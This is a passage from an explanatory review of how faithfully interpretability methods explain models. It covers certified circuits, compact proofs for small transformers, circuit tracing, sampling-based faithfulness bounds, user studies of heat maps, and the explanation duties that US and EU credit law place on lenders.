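r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

where p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree. In the main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, which gives r = 1. To cover five changes with the same τ, each run would have to delete about 89% of the examples. By storing intermediate results, Anani and colleagues kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

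A stable circuit can still be unfaithful. On the standard ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits for single classes recognised 95% of the images in their class, while the full network recognised 78%. On a harder set of photographs, the figures were 94% and 7%. A circuit that is right where the model is wrong has not reproduced what the model did, although Anani and colleagues present the circuits' higher accuracy as an advantage. The test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model.

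### Turning a mechanism into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an account of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the model on every input would establish its exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of the model. A good account should allow a much shorter proof of a bound close to that figure.

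Their model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The mechanism they found has two steps:

1. The model pays more attention to larger numbers. An increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4.
2. It copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to the attention they receive.

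When the four numbers are 50, 40, 40 and 40, practically all the attention goes to the 50, but when they are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets only about 53%, so small disturbances matter more. The second step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

The proofs use this mechanism to reduce the number of cases. For example, Gross and colleagues show that the model must give the right answer for 10, 30, 50, 20 if it does so for certain simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. A shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers alike, because they receive little attention. Where the proof doesn't calculate something exactly, it assumes the worst possible value.

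| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the worst case | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The third is shorter still, but it leaves nearly 30 percentage points of the model's actual accuracy unaccounted for.

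These bounds hold even if the account of the mechanism is wrong, since the proof assumes the worst about everything the account leaves out. A made-up mechanism would therefore normally produce a weak bound or a long proof. Gross and colleagues found some direct evidence that faithfulness matters. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size. The bounds tended to be better for copies of the model where this assumption was closer to the truth, and in the clearest case this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

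But the last two rows of the table use the same mechanism, and the bound doubles between them only because of a mathematical trick. A weak bound may therefore reflect a clumsy proof rather than an unfaithful explanation. A strong bound is better evidence if the proof is short, but it still concerns only how often the outputs are right, so it supports the proposed mechanism only indirectly.

Compact proofs may also help researchers choose between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams studying the same mathematical task proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, both apparently valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they account for several qualities of a good explanation at once. Wu and colleagues later showed that, for tasks of this kind, a more detailed explanation gave a better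 bound from a proof of the same length.

### Errors that add up

The main obstacle to longer calculations is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention calculation in their model multiplies several matrices together. They could replace each matrix with a simple approximation that left only a small error. But nobody knew how the errors would combine, so they had to assume that the errors always reinforced each other. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

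The same thing happens from layer to layer. If ε is the error that reaches a layer and K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, the error after it is at most

K·ε + the new error made in that layer.

If each layer can at most double the error it receives (K = 2) and adds up to 0.1 of its own, the limit on the total error grows from 0.1 after one layer to 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 1.5 after four, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable account of why they cancel. If so, an understandable explanation of a deep network could be almost exactly right yet impossible to prove accurate this way.

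Follow-up work has made progress on single layers. Gross and colleagues' model had no MLP layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

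Yip and colleagues found that each neuron calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. The sum of these areas approximates an integral equal to a multiple of cos(k(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c, where k is one of a few frequencies the model uses. This value is largest when c is the right answer. Using this account, they proved an upper limit on the MLP's error without running it on every pair of numbers, in time proportional to the number of weights. The limit was "non-vacuous", meaning only that it was smaller than the quantity being approximated. They confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

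Writing such proofs by hand doesn't scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a proof could in principle be generated from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. Its main test model, which writes simple children's stories, has 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the model that picks the largest number. The method gave useful bounds within single MLP layers but no useful bounds for the whole model.

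Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron together. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total influence on a neuron. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but also increased the crosscoder's own error by about 20%. The change makes the explanation easier to verify but slightly less accurate as a description of the model.

### Circuit tracing without proof

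Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best-known attempt to explain how a large commercial model works, but it doesn't guarantee that its explanations are faithful. The researchers trained a replacement model in which more readable features replace the MLP layers. For each prompt, they added error terms equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce, and reused the original model's attention patterns. This produced a graph of how the features influence each other and the output, which the researchers simplified before reading it.

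With the error terms included, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence of faithfulness because the error terms would make any replacement match. Without them, the largest replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The researchers said they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

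They tested parts of their graphs by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the output changed as predicted. Such tests can support particular links in a graph, but not the claim that the graph contains everything that mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists incompleteness and scalability among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability.

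Circuit tracing and compact proofs both leave part of the model unexplained. Circuit tracing inserts that part's actual value for the prompt in question, so the unexplained part doesn't worsen the match, however large it is. A compact proof has to assume that the unexplained part does as much harm as it could on every possible input. This is largely why researchers can apply circuit tracing to a commercial language model, while compact proofs for whole models have so far worked only on very small ones.

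## Degrees of faithfulness and faithfulness for a purpose

Nobody has produced a proven explanation of everything a large model does, and Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to stop expecting complete faithfulness. But doctors, developers and banks need to know how far they can rely on the explanations they have. Two alternatives to demanding complete faithfulness are to measure faithfulness by degrees and to demand only what the explanation's purpose requires.

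Jacovi and Goldberg suggested two ways to grade faithfulness. One grades a method for a particular model and task, so it might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. The other grades it for part of the input space, such as a group of similar inputs or even a single input. For example, the line y = x would be completely faithful to |x| for positive numbers but would fail for negative ones. They wanted researchers to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice", but left the formal definitions to others.

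### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two such measures for models that sort inputs into classes. Both are probabilities. For an input x, a model f and an explanation e(x), a tester draws a second input x′ at random from the inputs the model receives in use:

- Consistency is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) if x′ gets the same explanation as x.
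- Sufficiency is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) if the explanation of x is also true of x′, whatever explanation x′ itself gets. (The erasure test called sufficiency is a different measure.)

Suppose a model classifies a photograph as savannah because it "contains a zebra". A second photograph also shows a zebra, but its explanation is "contains a baobab tree". This photograph counts towards the sufficiency of the zebra explanation but not towards its consistency.

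For the loan model, imagine a method that explains each decision with one condition:

| Applicants | Decision | Explanation | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four kinds with a guarantor | approve | has a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| Steady income, no past default, no guarantor | approve | has a steady income | 1 | 3/4 |
| The other three kinds | refuse | has no guarantor | 1 | 3/4 |

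"Has a steady income" is true of four kinds of applicant, and the lender refuses one of them. If all eight kinds are equally common, the method as a whole has a consistency of 1 and a sufficiency of 7/8.

These scores depend on who applies. If nobody with a steady income, a past default and no guarantor applied, the sufficiency of "has a steady income" would rise to 1, even though the model had not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also split a dataset about people's incomes into two populations with different shares of high earners. Of four explanation methods, Anchors was the most consistent in one population, at 0.93, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other, at 0.89.

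Perfect consistency is easy to achieve. SHAP has it in theory because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so anyone can recover the output from them. An explanation that only repeated the decision would also be perfectly consistent. Neither measure depends on the steps the model takes to reach its output.

To estimate the scores, a tester draws n inputs and, for each one, calculates how many of the others with the same explanation got the same output. For sufficiency, the tester uses all the others of which the explanation is true. An explanation with no other input to compare it with counts as zero. The number of inputs needed therefore depends on K, the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most ε if

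n ≥ K · (12/ε) · log(3/ε).

With 2,048 explanations and a typical error of 0.1 (so ε = 0.01), this comes to about 14 million inputs. Far fewer may be enough in practice. When Dasgupta and colleagues used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves as both the model and its explanation, the true scores were 1, and 4,300 inputs gave an estimate of 0.9.

They also tested ways of highlighting words in film reviews:

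| What the method highlights | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word | 0 | 0 |

A method that highlights every word has true scores of 1, but it gives each review a different explanation, so the tester has no reviews with the same explanation to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is different, a method with perfect scores and one with scores of 0.5 can give identical explanations on every finite sample. A full trace of the model's calculation is completely faithful, but this kind of test could not confirm that, for the same reason.

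### What 3,000 matches show

A simpler test is possible if an explanation predicts the model's output for any input. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from those the model receives, and every prediction is correct. If the explanation were wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the probability of 3,000 correct predictions in a row would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. In general, if all n predictions are correct, the error rate is below about 3/n at the same confidence. One wrong prediction in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

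The same reasoning works for claims about what happens inside a model, where a match means the explanation correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks testers to state which inputs and interventions their result covers. For example, a tester might give each internal variable named in an explanation a probability p of being replaced with its value from another input. A good result at p = 0.1 covers only mild changes, so it doesn't guarantee a good result at p = 0.5, where about half the variables are replaced at once.

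Many tests give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a match or a miss. A standard formula then gives the number of tests needed for a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 tests. With 3,000 tests, the margin is 2.5 points. Asiaee warns that this holds only if the tester chose the number of tests in advance. Testers who check results as they come in and stop when the results look good give themselves many chances of a lucky run. Asiaee describes a margin that stays valid however often testers check, but it is wider, at 5.8 points for 3,000 tests. A more refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

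An explanation with a proven error rate below 0.1% can still miss rare behavior. Suppose a model behaves differently when an input contains a trigger that occurs in one input in a million. The probability that 3,000 random inputs include no trigger is 99.7%, so a test on those inputs would almost certainly not reveal that an explanation had omitted the trigger.

The inputs may also change after the test. If all the errors concern a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants, and the lender then advertises to that group until it makes up 20%, the error rate rises to 20%.

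An adversary doesn't choose inputs at random, so a low average error rate gives no protection against one. The adversary needs only one input on which the explanation is wrong, if they can find it and use it repeatedly. Testers can search for failures too, and Asiaee shows how to do this without distorting the estimated average error rate. If they sample a suspicious kind of input twice as often as it occurs in use, they count each of those results half as much. This helps them find failures only if they suspect the right kind of input.

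### Objections to grading

Judging how faithful an explanation is requires a measure of faithfulness, but the existing measures often disagree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that rankings of image explanation methods based on such measures could be untrustworthy.

One reply is that a degree is meaningful once the tester has stated what it measures. Interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* defines, is the share of interventions after which an algorithm and a network give the same output. But if a tester only copies activations between runs on the same input, the interventions change nothing, and the score is just the share of matching outputs. A score of 0.9 can therefore be evidence about a model's steps or only about its outputs, depending on the interventions. Because scores of 0.9 from different tests may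 measure different things, it would be wrong to treat "90% faithful" as a property of an explanation independent of the test.

Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, every model's explanations helped observers predict its behavior on average. But on the dataset of moral dilemmas about driving, one Gemma 3 model's explanations scored −30.4%, where zero means no help, so observers predicted the model better without them. Moral dilemmas are presumably where people would especially want a true explanation.

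Testers can report results for each group separately, as Jacovi and Goldberg's grading by region would require, but this soon takes a very large number of tests. To be 95% confident that one group's error rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 3,000 matches, or 300,000 for 100 groups. To be 95% confident about all 100 groups at once, the tester needs about 760,000. A single decision has no error rate, so a grade for one input needs other evidence, such as a proof or tests on similar inputs.

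Rudin objects that a partly faithful explanation may be useless to the person reading it. If an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which. She concludes that users can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

This objection is persuasive for a defendant or a loan applicant, who gets one explanation and cannot check it. It is less persuasive for a developer looking for faults, who can treat each explanation as a suggestion and test it. The objection is also weaker if users can identify some of the errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 explanations are wrong, and a check rejects 90 of those along with 90 of the 900 right ones. Only 10 of the remaining 820 are wrong, or about 1.2%. But measuring how well such a check works requires explanations already known to be right or wrong, which nobody has for ordinary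 neural models.

### Whether more faithful explanations are more useful

If degrees of faithfulness matter in practice, people should learn more from more faithful explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people and six methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Participants studied a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new images without explanations.

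The explanations helped people predict a model's decisions in two of the three tasks. In one, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had seen one method's heat maps correctly predicted 84% of the model's decisions, compared with 63% for people who had seen no explanations. In another, some methods helped people predict how a model classified leaves. No method helped in the remaining task, where the model often confused two species of fox.

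Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the most important pixels and recording how far the model's score fell. The relation between this measure and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. They suspect that heat maps fail for similar-looking classes because they show which parts of an image the model used but not which features of those parts mattered. If the maps highlight the ears for two kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the ears' shape or colour mattered.

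This is good evidence that the deletion score predicted usefulness poorly. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because deleting pixels produces unnatural images and the study covered only six methods. The participants were also lay people who spent five to eight minutes on the task.

*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) suggests that some user studies found no effect because their measures, such as multiple-choice questions, were too insensitive. That might be true of the fox task, but Colin and colleagues did detect effects in the other two.

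Later work has mostly concerned language models' explanations of themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as observers, and treats their success at predicting the model's behavior as both a special case of faithfulness and a measure of usefulness. Under that definition, faithfulness and usefulness can hardly differ. The observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were other models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such observers may ignore the explanation and rely on what they already know about the task. This could hide a real benefit but couldn't create the appearance of one, so the positive results still count. They show that the explanations contain information about the model, but not whether people would learn more from a more faithful explanation.

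### Reasons for refusing credit

In some settings, the law partly determines what an explanation has to get right. Shanklin and colleagues examine what American rules do and don't settle about the notices in which lenders give their principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rules therefore require much less than complete faithfulness, because they limit what the notice must explain, but they don't allow errors in the reasons it gives.

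The federal regulator stated in 2022 that the duty to give reasons applied equally to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but a 2026 rule that changed other parts of the regulation left the duty in place.

Shanklin and colleagues study a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

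As with any baseline, the choice of reference can change the result. Suppose a lender gives one point per thousand dollars of income and five points per year of credit history. An applicant with $30,000 and two years falls short of the pass mark. Compared with someone just above the mark, with $35,000 and six years, the applicant loses 5 points on income and 20 on history, so history is the main reason. Compared with a much stronger applicant, with $90,000 and eight years, the same applicant loses 60 and 30, and income becomes the main reason.

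Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score in this setting. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it is meant to help people see where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this choice, although their own example uses a stronger profile.

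The rules don't settle how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments and recent credit inquiries each raise it separately.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
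| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

Ranking factors by the last column would not solve the problem. The notice would list the short history and the high credit use, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4, the same as correcting one. And if either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, neither would appear to matter, as in the erasure tests. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify it, but don't propose a rule to replace it.

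### Why a formula is not enough in European law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a person can demand to know about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

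An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the firm should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her verify this, the firm would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a firm from explaining it. The court based this on the right's main purpose, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A full trace of the model, the one explanation that is certain to be completely faithful, would therefore be inadequate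 on its own.

The court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For the loan applicant in the bottom row, who has no steady income, a past default and no guarantor, this could be "With a guarantor, you would have been approved." The statement is true, short and useful for deciding what to do next. But it describes only the model's outputs, and the court didn't explain how this fits with its demand for an explanation of the procedure actually applied. Its non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says people must be able to understand both which data the firm used and how it used them.

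The ruling also affects who can check an explanation. If a firm believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule against access to trade secrets. The customer may therefore receive a short explanation that she can't verify herself, while a court has the formula and could compare the explanation with it.
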